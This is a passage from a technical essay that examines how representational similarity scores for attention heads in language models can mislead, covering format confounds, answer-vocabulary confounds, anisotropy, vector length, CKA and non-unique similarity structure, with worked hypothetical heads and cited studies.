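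Exact ties among a head's own similarities can break this equivalence. They might arise if researchers computed the similarities at low numerical precision, which can round many nearby values to the same number. Ties reduce the spread of a head's ranks, and Spearman's formula divides by that spread. If two heads have the same AUC, and it is above 0.5, the one with more ties would therefore get the higher Spearman score. Tau-a and $\rho_a$ don't adjust for ties. A head whose output never changes has a similarity of 1 for every pair, so its ranks have no spread and its Spearman correlation is undefined. Pinier and colleagues place heads with undefined scores at the bottom of the ranking.

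The choice of coefficient does matter when researchers compare design matrices, for instance to decide whether a head encodes concept or format more strongly. Neither Spearman's correlation nor tau-a puts the two scores on one scale. In the February 2026 design, the ceiling for question type is 1.4 times the ceiling for concept under Spearman's correlation and twice the ceiling for concept under tau-a. The factor $2f(1-f)$ is the share of cell comparisons for which a design matrix predicts an order. That share is 24% for concept and 49% for question type, and the remaining comparisons add nothing to tau-a.

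Whether that is a fault depends on the question. Tau-a or $\rho_a$ is a reasonable choice for finding which hypothesis accounts for more of a head's similarity structure, because a matrix that predicts the order of twice as many cells should be able to score higher. The AUC is better for finding which attribute the head separates more cleanly, because the share of pairs with that attribute should not affect the answer. With either choice, we still need to determine how large a difference between two scores must be to be meaningful, which is harder to judge because each prompt appears in more than a thousand pairs.

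## High scores that do not come from a format-independent concept

A concept score pools every pair of prompts and counts each pair equally, whether the two prompts share a format (two English antonym lists) or not (an English list and a multiple-choice question). Only pairs in different formats test whether a head's output stays similar when the format changes. A head can therefore get part of its score without encoding a format-independent concept. It can also score highly by encoding something else that accompanies the concept in every format.

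### What same-format pairs do to the score

The 550,725 pairs of prompts in the February 2026 set divide like this:

| | Same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 25,725 | 52,500 |
| Different concept | 157,500 | 315,000 |

A hypothetical "format-bound" head has outputs that form 21 tight clusters, one for each concept in each format, and the clusters point in unrelated directions. Its vectors for English antonym lists are no closer to its vectors for multiple-choice antonym questions than to those for multiple-choice plural questions. This head does not meet the definition of conceptual invariance at all, yet its concept score is about 0.20.

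The AUC shows where the score comes from. The 25,725 same-concept pairs that lie within a single cluster are more similar than every different-concept pair. The other 52,500 same-concept pairs are at chance, so they win half of their comparisons:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{25{,}725 \times 1 + 52{,}500 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{78{,}225} = 0.664$$

Multiplying $2\,\text{AUC} - 1$ by the ceiling of 0.605 gives 0.20. (This is an average. With only 21 clusters, the luck of their directions would put some heads higher and others lower.)

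Pooling can also hide a concept. Suppose that a head's output is the sum of a concept component of length 1 and a format component of length 3, and that all the components are at right angles. Two prompts then have a similarity of 1 if they share both attributes, 0.9 if they share only the format, 0.1 if they share only the concept and 0 if they share neither. Add a little noise to break the ties. This "format-dominated" head separates all seven concepts perfectly in every format. But its same-concept pairs in different formats beat only the 315,000 pairs that share nothing, and lose to the 157,500 that share a format. They win two-thirds of their comparisons:

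$$\text{AUC} = \frac{25{,}725 \times 1 + 52{,}500 \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{78{,}225} = 0.776$$

The score is 0.33, little more than half the ceiling. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a similar but more general warning that RSA can mislead when some features drive a representation more than others.

A third hypothetical head also scores 0.33. For each concept, it has one cluster for the open-ended lists in every language and an unrelated cluster for the multiple-choice version. Of the 78,225 same-concept pairs, 43,225 are in the same cluster, which gives a score of 0.605 × 43,225 / 78,225 ≈ 0.33. So the same score can come from a head that encodes the concept in all three formats along with a strong format signal, or from a "language-only" head whose representations of lists and multiple choice have nothing in common.

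This is less of a worry for the very highest scores. In the 2025 verbal set, a head that was at chance between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts could score at most 0.65, even if it scored perfectly on every other comparison. The best head scored 0.75, so its outputs must encode something about the concept that both question types share. A lower score, such as 0.4, does not guarantee this.

### The same vectors or the same structure

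"Consistent across formats" can mean that a head produces the same vectors for a concept in every format, as the definition $f(t(x)) = f(x)$ requires. It can also mean that the concepts have the same arrangement relative to one another within each format, even if the vectors themselves differ between formats.

A head can have identical similarity matrices for two formats even if its vectors for one format have no similarity to its vectors for the other. Suppose that rotating a head's vectors for open-ended prompts gives its vectors for the matching multiple-choice prompts. Rotation leaves cosine similarities unchanged, so the two formats have identical similarity matrices. But if the rotation moves the vectors into dimensions that the open-ended prompts don't use, the cosine similarity between the formats is 0 for every concept.

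Pinier and colleagues used a structural cross-format measure. For each head, they made one dissimilarity matrix from 200 multiple-choice items and another from 200 open-ended items, both in English, and took Spearman's correlation between the two. The calculation never compares a multiple-choice vector with an open-ended one. As a baseline for their ablation experiments, they used the average correlation for 73 high-scoring heads in the later layers of Llama 3.1 70B, which was 0.40.

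Most of a correlation of 0.40 between formats could come from heads that merely tell the patterns apart within each format. Each matrix has 19,900 pairs of items, of which 2,400, or 12.1%, share a pattern. If a format-bound head ranks those pairs above all others in both formats, and its rankings are otherwise unrelated between formats, the expected correlation is $3f(1-f)$ with $f = 0.121$, or about 0.32. Real heads probably separate the patterns less cleanly, which would lower this baseline and make 0.40 stronger evidence of a format-independent concept.

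This difference matters for monitoring because a probe trained on open-ended prompts measures fixed directions in a head's activations. It fails on multiple-choice prompts if the head encodes the concept in different directions there, even if the similarity structure matches closely across the two formats.

Low similarity between formats does not prove that a head uses different directions. Opiełka and colleagues examined three heads in Llama 3.1 70B that ranked in the top ten by activation patching in all three formats. The outputs of these heads clustered by concept within multiple choice, but outputs for the same concept were nearly at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. They inferred that any abstract representation in these heads is not linearly accessible in a format-independent way.

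That inference is too strong, and the format-dominated head is a counterexample. Its similarity for the same concept across formats is only 0.1, but a detector aligned with the antonym component would respond equally to antonyms in all three formats. Its similarity of 0.9 between different concepts in one format is close to the average of 0.90 that the paper reports for function vectors within a question type. Cosine similarity depends on how large the shared component is relative to the rest of the vector, so it can be low even when a detector can read the shared component perfectly.

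### Attributes that accompany the concept

If a head produces the same vectors in every format, something about the prompts is constant, but it may not be the relation between inputs and outputs. In the verbal prompt sets, for example, past-tense answers are verbs, and plural answers are nouns that usually end in "s" in English, French and Spanish. Answers to category questions come from a limited vocabulary of words like "fruit" and "colour", and translation answers are in a different language from their queries.

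These links remain in multiple-choice prompts. All four options in a plural question are plurals, so the plural form is available to every head that attends to the options. A head could average the answer words in a prompt and produce a stable vector for "plural" without comparing any input with its output.

A "word-form" head that recognises plurals and past-tense verbs but treats the other five concepts as a single group would have a concept score of 0.32. All its same-concept pairs would rank high, but so would 225,000 of the 472,500 different-concept pairs, giving an AUC of 0.76. Its concept score would also be 0.32 on cross-format pairs alone, because word form, like the concept, stays the same when the format changes.

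Heads that summarise answers seem to exist. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes heads that recognise which labels a task uses from heads that learn how to assign them. The recognition heads attend mostly to the labels in the worked examples, and the learning heads mostly to the query. Across seven datasets, the recognition heads overlapped more between tasks than the learning heads did. But these tasks have a small set of fixed labels, whereas a list of antonyms has a different answer in every line, so the finding shows only that the confound is plausible.

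Nobody seems to have tested whether concept heads work this way. The scrambled prompts that Opiełka and colleagues made for activation patching (house → cold, eagle → small) would be suitable, because they keep answers typical of antonym prompts but remove the relation. Concept scores on these prompts should fall sharply for heads that encode the relation and stay high for heads that encode the answer vocabulary. Scoring only antonym prompts against synonym prompts would also be a useful check, since both use similar kinds of everyday words.

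The multiple-choice format rules out one version of the problem. Its next token is a letter whichever concept the prompt illustrates, so a head that only prepares the next token can't form concept clusters there. Opiełka and colleagues also ran a control with unlabelled options. At least in Llama 3.1 70B, concept vectors did not group the multiple-choice prompts by format in this control, whereas function vectors did. But the control provides little evidence about answer vocabulary, because the model answers with a word, which restores the cue that the letters removed.

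The sequence task avoids the vocabulary problem because Pinier and colleagues assigned words to patterns at random. But other properties still vary with the pattern, such as the number of distinct elements. AAABAAAB and ABBAABBA have two, ABBCABBC and ABCAABCA have three, ABCDEEDC has five, and the other three patterns have four. A head that encoded only this count would have a concept score of 0.47 out of a possible 0.57. The count is a real property of the pattern, independent of alphabet and response format, but it does not determine which element comes next.

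Pinier and colleagues note a similar overlap in their own study. In five of the eight patterns, the only symbol that appears once is also the correct answer. This overlap affects their comparison of human gaze with "novelty heads", which attend to the odd symbol out. The average correlation was 0.47 for those five patterns and 0.12 for the other three. These averages don't show whether people looked at the symbol because it was rare or because it was the answer.

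### Controls that use the similarity matrix

The usual safeguard is to score each head against other design matrices. Pinier and colleagues did this for response format and alphabet, and wrote that using varied prompts "does not prove format invariance". A low format score doesn't prove it either. The format-bound head scores only 0.11 against a matrix for the three formats, because most prompts that share a format differ in concept and so lie in unrelated clusters. Its concept score is 0.20, so judged by these two scores it looks like a weak concept head.

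Partial correlation goes further, by removing from both the head's similarities and the concept matrix whatever the format matrix can predict. With $r_{HC}$ for the concept score, $r_{HF}$ for the format score and $r_{CF}$ for the correlation between the two design matrices, it is

$$r_{HC \cdot F} = \frac{r_{HC} - r_{HF}\,r_{CF}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{HF}^2)(1 - r_{CF}^2)}}$$

This raises the format-dominated head's score from 0.33 to 0.58 but leaves the format-bound head at 0.20. Every concept appears equally often in every format, so $r_{CF}$ is almost exactly 0 and there is almost nothing to subtract. The format-bound head's clusters depend on the combination of concept and format, which neither matrix describes alone.

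A regression can include a concept matrix, a format matrix and a third matrix with a 1 only for pairs that share both concept and format. With a constant, these three predictors exactly fit the average rank of each of the four groups of pairs. The coefficient for concept is therefore the average rank of pairs that share only the concept minus the average rank of pairs that share neither, so same-format pairs no longer affect the comparison.

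It is simpler to leave out the same-format pairs and score the remaining 367,500. Neuroscientists did the equivalent with brain scans in *Dorsolateral prefrontal activity supports a cognitive space organization of cognitive control*. They built a matrix of 1,400 scans from 35 people, removed every cell that compared a person with themselves, and put the rest into a regression model.

The table compares these options for the four hypothetical heads.

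| Head | All pairs | Format partialled out | Cross-format pairs | Open-ended against multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format-bound | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Format-dominated | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Language-only | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Word-form | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The language-only head still scores 0.20 on cross-format pairs because English and foreign-language lists count as different formats. Researchers should therefore report each pair of formats separately. The word-form head cannot be identified from any of the columns. Detecting it would require a design matrix for word form or better prompts.

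In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) made 36 images of single objects, one for each combination of six colours and six shapes. They ran each image through a model twice, once asking about the object's shape and once about its colour, and compared the similarity matrix at each layer with one design matrix for shape and another for colour. The shape matrix fitted better under both prompts, but asking about colour weakened its fit and strengthened the fit of the colour matrix.

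There is only one image per combination of shape and colour, so any two images of the same shape differ in colour. The shape score is therefore a cross-colour score, and a representation with 36 unrelated clusters would score about 0. Each attribute is shared by one-seventh of the pairs, which makes the two scores directly comparable. However, the design links the scores slightly because every same-colour pair counts as a different-shape pair, so the fall in one fit and the rise in the other are not quite separate findings.

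When prompts can't balance an attribute, researchers have to measure it and remove it statistically. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people which of three German nouns was the odd one out and compared the resulting word similarities with those of language models. They suspected that both sets of similarities depended on concreteness, which distinguishes words like "table" from words like "justice", so they used regression to remove the part of each word vector that concreteness could predict. Agreement between people and models fell by 20.6% on average, while removing word frequency, word length or spelling similarity lowered it by at most 7.6%.

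The same approach could remove word form from head outputs, but it can't separate attributes that nearly coincide. In the German nouns, concreteness correlated at 0.93 with imageability (how easily a word calls up a mental picture), so it is hard to tell from the data which of them matters. Likewise, if every plural prompt has plural answers and no other prompt does, removing plural answers also removes the concept.

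An earlier correction subtracts the similarity of the inputs themselves. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, noticed that two image networks with random weights could appear almost identical, because images with similar pixels stay similar in the first layers of nearly any network. On a measure closely related to RSA, two random networks had a similarity of 0.99, and a pretrained network and its fine-tuned copy had 0.95. For each network they replaced the similarity matrix $K$ with

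$$K - \hat\alpha K^0$$

where $K^0$ is the similarity matrix of the raw inputs and $\hat\alpha$ is the multiple of it that fits $K$ best. The random pair fell to 0.43 and the related pair to 0.72, which put them in a sensible order.

This method assumes that input similarity has a linear effect. Cui and colleagues found that nonlinear terms added little, though slightly more in deep layers. The method suits attention heads less well than image models, because pixels give an obvious measure of input similarity, while for prompts a researcher would have to choose between shared words, shared layout and similar meaning. A single matrix combining all three would also miss the format-bound head, for the same reason that partial correlation does.

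### Training in one format and testing in another

A more direct test is to train a linear classifier to predict the concept from a head's outputs in one format, then apply it unchanged to another. Accuracy would fall to chance (one in seven) for the format-bound head but stay near 100% for the format-dominated head. In the latter case, all the training prompts have the same format component, so the classifier bases its weights on the differences between concepts. Moving to a new format changes only components at right angles to those differences, so the predictions stay the same.

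In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) ran both RSA and this test on five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters, using the whole residual stream at the last token rather than single heads. Their 324 texts express 18 reasoning concepts, such as modus ponens, in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. The best concept scores were 0.10 to 0.20, against 0.43 to 0.53 for form. The two scores have different maximum values, which exaggerates the gap, but form still scores higher after conversion to AUC (at least 0.83, against at most 0.76 for concept). Classifiers trained on one form and tested on another were still right 33% to 60% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

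The residual stream resembles the format-dominated head more than the format-bound one. Yuan and Su then averaged each concept's vectors over all six forms, which largely cancels the effect of form, and found the ten directions along which the averages differed most. Within those ten dimensions, the concept scores rose to between 0.32 and 0.37, and the form scores fell to 0.12 or less. A concept that barely shows up in a global similarity matrix can therefore be easy to find in a few dimensions.

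Confounded attributes can still raise cross-format decoding accuracy. A classifier using the word-form head would identify plural and past tense every time and guess among the other five concepts, scoring 43% in any format. Yuan and Su's result may have a similar weakness. They use only three instances of each concept, repeat them in every form, and don't describe keeping any out of training. Their English and French examples of modus ponens are both about rain making the ground wet, so a classifier could transfer by recognising the topic. Topic can't explain the whole result, since the Python and mathematical versions don't mention rain, but the average accuracy over all pairs of forms doesn't show how much it explains.

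The test would be easy to run on concept heads. Pinier and colleagues trained a classifier on multiple-choice trials to identify the pattern from the outputs of their high-scoring heads. It was 100% accurate in cross-validation, but they don't report a separate accuracy for open-ended trials. For the verbal prompts, researchers would also need to keep the test word pairs and their translations out of the training set. Otherwise a classifier that had learned "hot" and "cold" from English lists could recognise "chaud" and "froid" without using a representation of antonymy.

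## What similarity matrices leave out

Better prompts and cross-format tests reduce errors caused by the prompts. A concept score can also mislead because cosine similarity ignores some information about the vectors it compares, or because a similarity matrix doesn't determine what a head computes.

### Vector length

Cosine similarity ignores length, so shrinking all of a head's outputs by a factor of a thousand would leave its concept score unchanged, even though the head would contribute a thousand times less to the residual stream. Pinier and colleagues scale each output to unit length before comparing outputs, which discards the same information.

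Heads that write very little are common. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 ways of identifying heads that a model can do without on a given input. They set the outputs of those heads to zero in 14 models and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On average, they could remove more than 12% of heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. The most reliable sign of an inactive head was a small average output compared with other heads in the same layer, which was among the three best signs in 13 of the 14 models. The 14 include Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two of the four models whose heads Opiełka and colleagues scored in 2026.

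Short output vectors often come from an "attention sink", a token that receives most of a head's attention although it carries little meaning. The sink is usually the first token, and its value vector is often close to zero. If a head gives 99% of its attention to a sink with a value of exactly zero and spreads the other 1% over the examples in the prompt, its output is one-hundredth as long as it would be without the sink but points in the same direction. If that direction depends only on the concept, the head still gets the highest possible score.

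A head with small outputs isn't necessarily useless. A later layer could amplify its output, and a head can be inactive on some text but not on other text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose which heads to remove for each input separately, and they cite earlier work on a head in Llama 2 that was inactive on Wikipedia text but not on text from GitHub. A head that is inactive on exam questions might be active on lists of antonyms. Researchers could check this by reporting the average norm of each head's output on the scoring prompts next to its score.

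Length matters again when researchers build a concept vector, because they add the heads' outputs without rescaling them. If one of five heads has outputs ten times as long as the others', the sum points in roughly the same direction as that head's output, even if that head ranked fifth.

### A shared mean

Vectors inside transformers often lie in a narrow cone, so any two have a high cosine similarity. Researchers call this anisotropy. A common cause is a large component that all the vectors share. Subtracting the mean of the vectors removes this component, but can also change which pairs are most similar.

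For example, suppose a head outputs two numbers. The first is 13 for a list and 7 for a multiple-choice prompt. The second is 1 for concept A and −1 for concept B. The four possible outputs are (13, 1), (7, 1), (13, −1) and (7, −1), and their mean is (10, 0).

| Pair of prompts | Cosine similarity | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept, different format (two pairs) | 0.998 | −0.8 |
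| Two lists with different concepts | 0.988 | 0.8 |
| Two multiple-choice prompts with different concepts | 0.960 | 0.8 |
| Different concept and format (two pairs) | 0.976 | −1 |

Before the subtraction, the same-concept pairs are the most similar, and the head's concept score is 0.85 and its format score is −0.43. Afterwards, its concept score is 0 and its format score is 0.87.

The reason is that a change along the direction of a long vector barely alters its angle, whereas a change at right angles to it does. Write each output as $m + d_i$, where $m$ is the mean and $d_i$ is the deviation for prompt $i$. If the mean is much longer than the deviations, then

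$$\cos(m + d_i,\; m + d_j) \approx 1 - \frac{\lVert d_i^{\perp} - d_j^{\perp} \rVert^2}{2\lVert m \rVert^2}$$

where $d^{\perp}$ is the part of a deviation at right angles to the mean. Every similarity is close to 1. That alone would do no harm, since Spearman's correlation uses only the order. But the order reflects only the perpendicular parts. In the example, format varies along the mean and so almost disappears, which flatters the concept. If concept and format swapped places, the concept score would be −0.43 before the subtraction and 0.87 after it.

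The original angles describe what the head writes, since later layers receive the whole vector, including the mean. The centred angles describe how a prompt differs from the average prompt in the set, so adding more lists to the set would shift that average and change every similarity. Neither version is the correct one. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, cite a similar warning from neuroscience by Ramírez, who found that subtracting the mean could make clearly distinct matrices highly correlated, and vice versa. Opiełka and colleagues define their score with cosine similarities of the uncentred head outputs. Reporting both versions would show whether a ranking depends on centring.

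### How large the shared component is

Recent measurements of whole hidden states show that the shared component can be very large. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, averaged the cosine similarities of random pairs of hidden states from language models. The averages ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 in the six models that they present as representative. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares the typical distance from the overall mean with the length of that mean. In GPT-2 the ratio of distance to length is about 0.8 in early and middle layers and 0.3 in the last. If the deviations were at right angles to the mean and to each other, a ratio of $r$ would give a typical cosine similarity of $1/(1 + r^2)$, or 0.61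 in the earlier layers and 0.92 in the last.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) includes two simple checks for a dominant shared direction. The first is the average cosine similarity of random pairs, and the second is the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors. Values near 1 indicate such a direction. For the two-number head, the values are 0.98 and 0.995. For real heads, the first check takes almost no extra computation, because it is the average of a similarity matrix the researcher already has.

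Results for hidden states may not apply to single heads, which write only part of the residual stream. The heads used to build function vectors seem to lack a large mean common to all prompts, at least when their outputs are added together. Opiełka and colleagues summed the outputs of the top five heads, ranked by activation patching, in Llama 3.1 70B and found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. They could not be nearly perpendicular if a large shared mean dominated both. These heads may instead have a different large mean for each format. Subtracting each format's own mean, rather than the overall mean, would remove that difference and reveal the concept in the format-dominated head described earlier. A monitor could not do this for a new format, because that format's mean would not have been measured.

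An attention sink can create a shared component. Some models add the same start marker to every prompt. No earlier text can influence that marker, so its value vector is the same each time. Unless that vector is zero, a head that attends to the marker adds a constant vector to its outputs. In a model without a start marker, the sink would probably be the first word. In Opiełka and colleagues' example prompts, this is "Q" for open-ended prompts and "Instruction" for multiple choice, so the sink could add a format signal instead.

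### A few large dimensions

Cosine similarity weights each coordinate in proportion to its size. If one of a head's 128 coordinates is around 100 and the other 127 are around 1, the large coordinate contributes 98.7% of the squared length. If the large coordinate is constant across inputs, it acts as a shared mean. If it varies with format, the similarity matrix will mostly reflect format, whatever the other 127 encode.

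*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites earlier reports of single activations with values in the thousands in large language models. It credits Timkey and van Schijndel with showing in 2021 that such "rogue dimensions" dominate cosine similarity, and with a way to correct for them by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the paper's own comparison of text embeddings, measures based on ranks or absolute differences did better than cosine similarity for the models whose embeddings were most crowded together.

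Cosine similarities do not change when the whole space rotates, which is one reason for using them. Standardising a head's activations removes this advantage. Whitening, a stronger correction, rescales all independent directions of variation to the same size. It would give the same similarities before and after the output projection, provided the projection loses no dimensions, but directions that contain only noise would count as much as any other.

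A large shared mean and a few dominant directions of variation don't always occur together. Holmström and colleagues counted how many directions hold 98% of the variance at one layer of each model. Qwen3-8B and the mostly English OPT-6.7B both have an average random similarity of 0.99, but the count is 2 for Qwen and 3,477 for OPT. Researchers should therefore check for both.

### Centred kernel alignment

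Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is another common way to compare similarity matrices. It uses dot products, which depend on length as well as angle, after subtracting the mean vector. If $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the two centred matrices, linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} \tilde K_{ij} \tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} \tilde K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} \tilde L_{ij}^2}}$$

The sums include the diagonal and use values rather than ranks. Researchers usually compute CKA between two networks or two sets of inputs, but the second matrix can also be a design matrix. The two-number head then has three quite different pairs of scores.

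| Measure | Concept | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman with cosine similarities | 0.85 | −0.43 |
| Spearman with centred cosine similarities | 0 | 0.87 |
| CKA | 0.11 | 0.99 |

CKA depends on how much of the variation each attribute causes. Format moves the head's output by 3 in either direction from the mean and concept moves it by 1, so format accounts for 90% of the variance. Because CKA multiplies the two matrices cell by cell, it gives large sources of variation even more weight than their share of the variance.

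Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares similarity matrices, can be uninformative about how well a model transfers between languages. Holmström and colleagues computed the CKA between each model's representations of the same sentences in different languages, then trained the model on a task in English and tested how well it performed the task in other languages. Qwen3-8B had a CKA of 0.63 and a transfer score of 0.67, while the smallest BLOOM model had a higher CKA (0.66) and a much lower transfer score (0.44). Across 21 models, CKA stayed between 0.58 and 0.73 and had no association with transfer. A measure based on each token's nearest neighbours had a rank correlation of 0.90 with transfer. CKA seems to fail here because a few directions dominate it in many of the models, while probes found the information about language mostly in the remaining directions.

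Switching from cosine similarity to CKA would therefore replace one bias with another. It would only partly fix the problem of length, because CKA's denominator removes a head's overall scale, so a head whose outputs are close to zero could still score well.

### Features that fill little of the variance

In the two-number example, a detector that reads only the second number identifies the concept every time, whatever the similarity matrix looks like. Ordinary training can produce networks in this state. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained small networks to report two features of a row of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted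 for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. On a plot of the two main directions of variation, the inputs formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature.

The networks did use the small signal. When Lampinen and colleagues moved the hidden vector along the direction of the hard feature, they could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every input without changing its answer about the easy one. This took a smaller movement than reversing the answer about the easy feature, because the two values of the hard feature were closer together.

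Learning order explains some of the gap, which narrowed when the networks learned the hard feature first. Features also tended to account for more of the variance when they were more common in the training data or had more possible answers. The bias toward easy features had exceptions. One kind of image network represented shape more strongly than colour even though it learned colour faster, and some optimisers produced a slight bias toward hard features when combined with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

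Because of these biases, two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even could appear less similar to each other under RSA than to a network that computed only easy features. Lampinen and colleagues used Euclidean distances for this test, but cosine distances gave similar results.

This result applies directly to scoring a single head because it concerns how features share the space within one system. The format of a prompt is often visible in its punctuation, while its concept is a relation that the model must infer from several examples. A head that uses the concept might therefore resemble the format-dominated head and get a low concept score. The seven concepts may also differ in how much variance they take up, with a simple change of word ending taking up more than cause and effect. How often this happens in attention heads is unknown. The experiments trained each network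 to output its features explicitly, whereas heads are not trained to output a concept such as "antonym". The strongest evidence from language models is that the information about language in Holmström and colleagues' models, and the reasoning concepts in Yuan and Su's, were easier to find outside the dominant directions.

### One function, many matrices

Two networks that compute exactly the same thing can have different similarity matrices. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show this with four artificial neurons that encode a direction on a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's activity is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The designer can rotate all four preferred directions together by a chosen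 angle $\varphi$.

Consider inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If $\varphi$ is 0, each input activates a single neuron, so all four response vectors are at right angles and every off-diagonal entry of the similarity matrix is 0. If $\varphi$ is 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons equally. Neighbouring inputs share one active neuron, and their similarity is one half. In general, for $0 \le \varphi < 90°$, the matrix is

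$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \rho & 0 & \rho \\ \rho & 1 & \rho & 0 \\ 0 & \rho & 1 & \rho \\ \rho & 0 & \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \rho = \sin\varphi \cos\varphi$$

A linear readout can recover the input perfectly for every $\varphi$, so the neurons carry the same information throughout the change in the matrix. Using cosine similarity does not remove this change, because all four vectors already have length 1.

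The same thing happened when Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce rotated copies of one image. The similarity between a network's representations of two rotated images depended on the offset the network happened to learn (a correlation of 0.76), but its reconstruction error did not (0.03). Correcting for input similarity, as Cui and colleagues proposed, cannot in general remove this effect.

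The result is weaker for concept scores than it looks. If a design matrix predicts that neighbouring inputs are more similar than opposite ones, the prediction is right for every $\varphi$ strictly between 0 and 90 degrees, so the Spearman score is 1, however small $\rho$ is. The score is undefined only at $\varphi = 0$, where all the similarities are tied. With other inputs or a little noise, the order of the similarities could also change. The effect shrinks as neurons are added. With 128 neurons that each respond to half the circle, similarities would vary by less than 0.0004, although training can make many neurons redundant and restore the larger effect. Attention heads also work differently, since they average value vectors and do not set negative numbers to zero, and the set of prompts has no obvious counterpart to rotation. The result is still a reason for caution when comparing heads,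 because one head's lower score need not mean that it carries less usable information than another.

A second result applies to attention heads almost without translation. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step between them:

$$\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$$

In a two-layer linear network with output $W_2W_1x$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, leaves the output unchanged but can change the hidden vectors $W_1x$ and their similarity matrix. Braun and colleagues considered all weights that give the same answers on the training data and found that they allow almost any arrangement of hidden vectors. In one example, they arranged the hidden vectors for a set of items in the shape of an elephant, and the network still gave the right answers.

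Once its attention weights are fixed, a head is a network of this kind. The value matrix $W_V$ corresponds to $W_1$ and the output projection $W$ to $W_2$. The hidden vector is $z$, which Pinier and colleagues used for their scores, and the output is $a$. The same freedom therefore makes cosine similarities of $z$ partly arbitrary.

Training may remove much of this freedom. Braun and colleagues showed that if the two sets of weights are as small as the task allows, the similarity matrix of the hidden layer is unique. They also showed that noise in the weights favours similarly constrained solutions, and suggested that ordinary training may do so as well. If a head has the smallest possible weights and $WW_V$ passes on one direction of its input three times as strongly as another, the stronger direction counts three times as much in dot products of $z$ and nine times as much in dot products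 of $a$. Scores from $z$ and $a$ can therefore differ even in this case, which real heads will fit only approximately.

Using $a$ does not show how the model uses the head's output. Later layers may ignore some directions in the residual stream, and a head could write anything in those directions without affecting the model's answers. Braun and colleagues showed that hidden activations can vary in a similar way in a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits. They rearranged the activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the network's classification of any training image.

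### Similar matrices from different features

Conversely, systems that rely on different features can have similar matrices. Dujmović and colleagues trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs and another on photographs with a single added pixel, whose position indicated the category. Without the pixel, the second network's accuracy was near chance, so it had learned almost nothing about the objects. But the researchers had placed the pixels closer together for categories that the first network represented similarly. On images with the pixel, the two networks were about as similar by RSA as two normally trained networks. When the pixel positions were unrelated to how the first network represented the categories, the similarity was much lower.

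They call this the mimic effect and reproduced it with brain recordings. Networks that relied on a small added patch matched the activity of a monkey's visual cortex as well as normally trained networks did. For human brain data, the researchers achieved a match without copying the measured distances, by placing the pixels according to an obvious hierarchy, with the pixels for animate things near each other and those for faces closer still.

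These experiments compare two systems whose features are both partly unknown. Dujmović and colleagues recommend instead comparing a system with a matrix built from an explicit hypothesis. A concept design matrix is built this way, which removes the uncertainty about what the target represents, but the head can still match it for the wrong reason. An accidental match is even easier in one respect, because a feature only needs to be similar within each concept and different between concepts to match a binary design matrix, rather than reproduce the whole pattern of larger and smaller distances needed to mimic a brain. The typical vocabulary of the answers might meet this condition.

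Dujmović and colleagues also describe a modulation effect, in which the same two systems look alike on one set of inputs and different on another. In their simplest case, two mathematical functions arrange birds and bicycles almost identically but dogs and aeroplanes differently. The effect applies fully to concept scores, which depend on the prompt set as well as the head. A high score on verbal concepts is therefore weak evidence about a head's score on other concepts, such as "previous" and "next", for which Opiełka and colleagues found no high-scoring head in 2025.

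### The score as a description of geometry

A concept score measures whether, on a given set of prompts, a head's outputs tend to form smaller angles when the prompts share a concept. None of these results makes that measurement false, because it doesn't depend on whether the model uses those angles or whether another model could do the same job with different ones. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth defend similarity matrices on similar grounds. In their ring, the matrix correctly distinguishes a code with one active neuron per input from a code with two. This helps show how the code is distributed across neurons, but it doesn't mean that the two codes convey different information.

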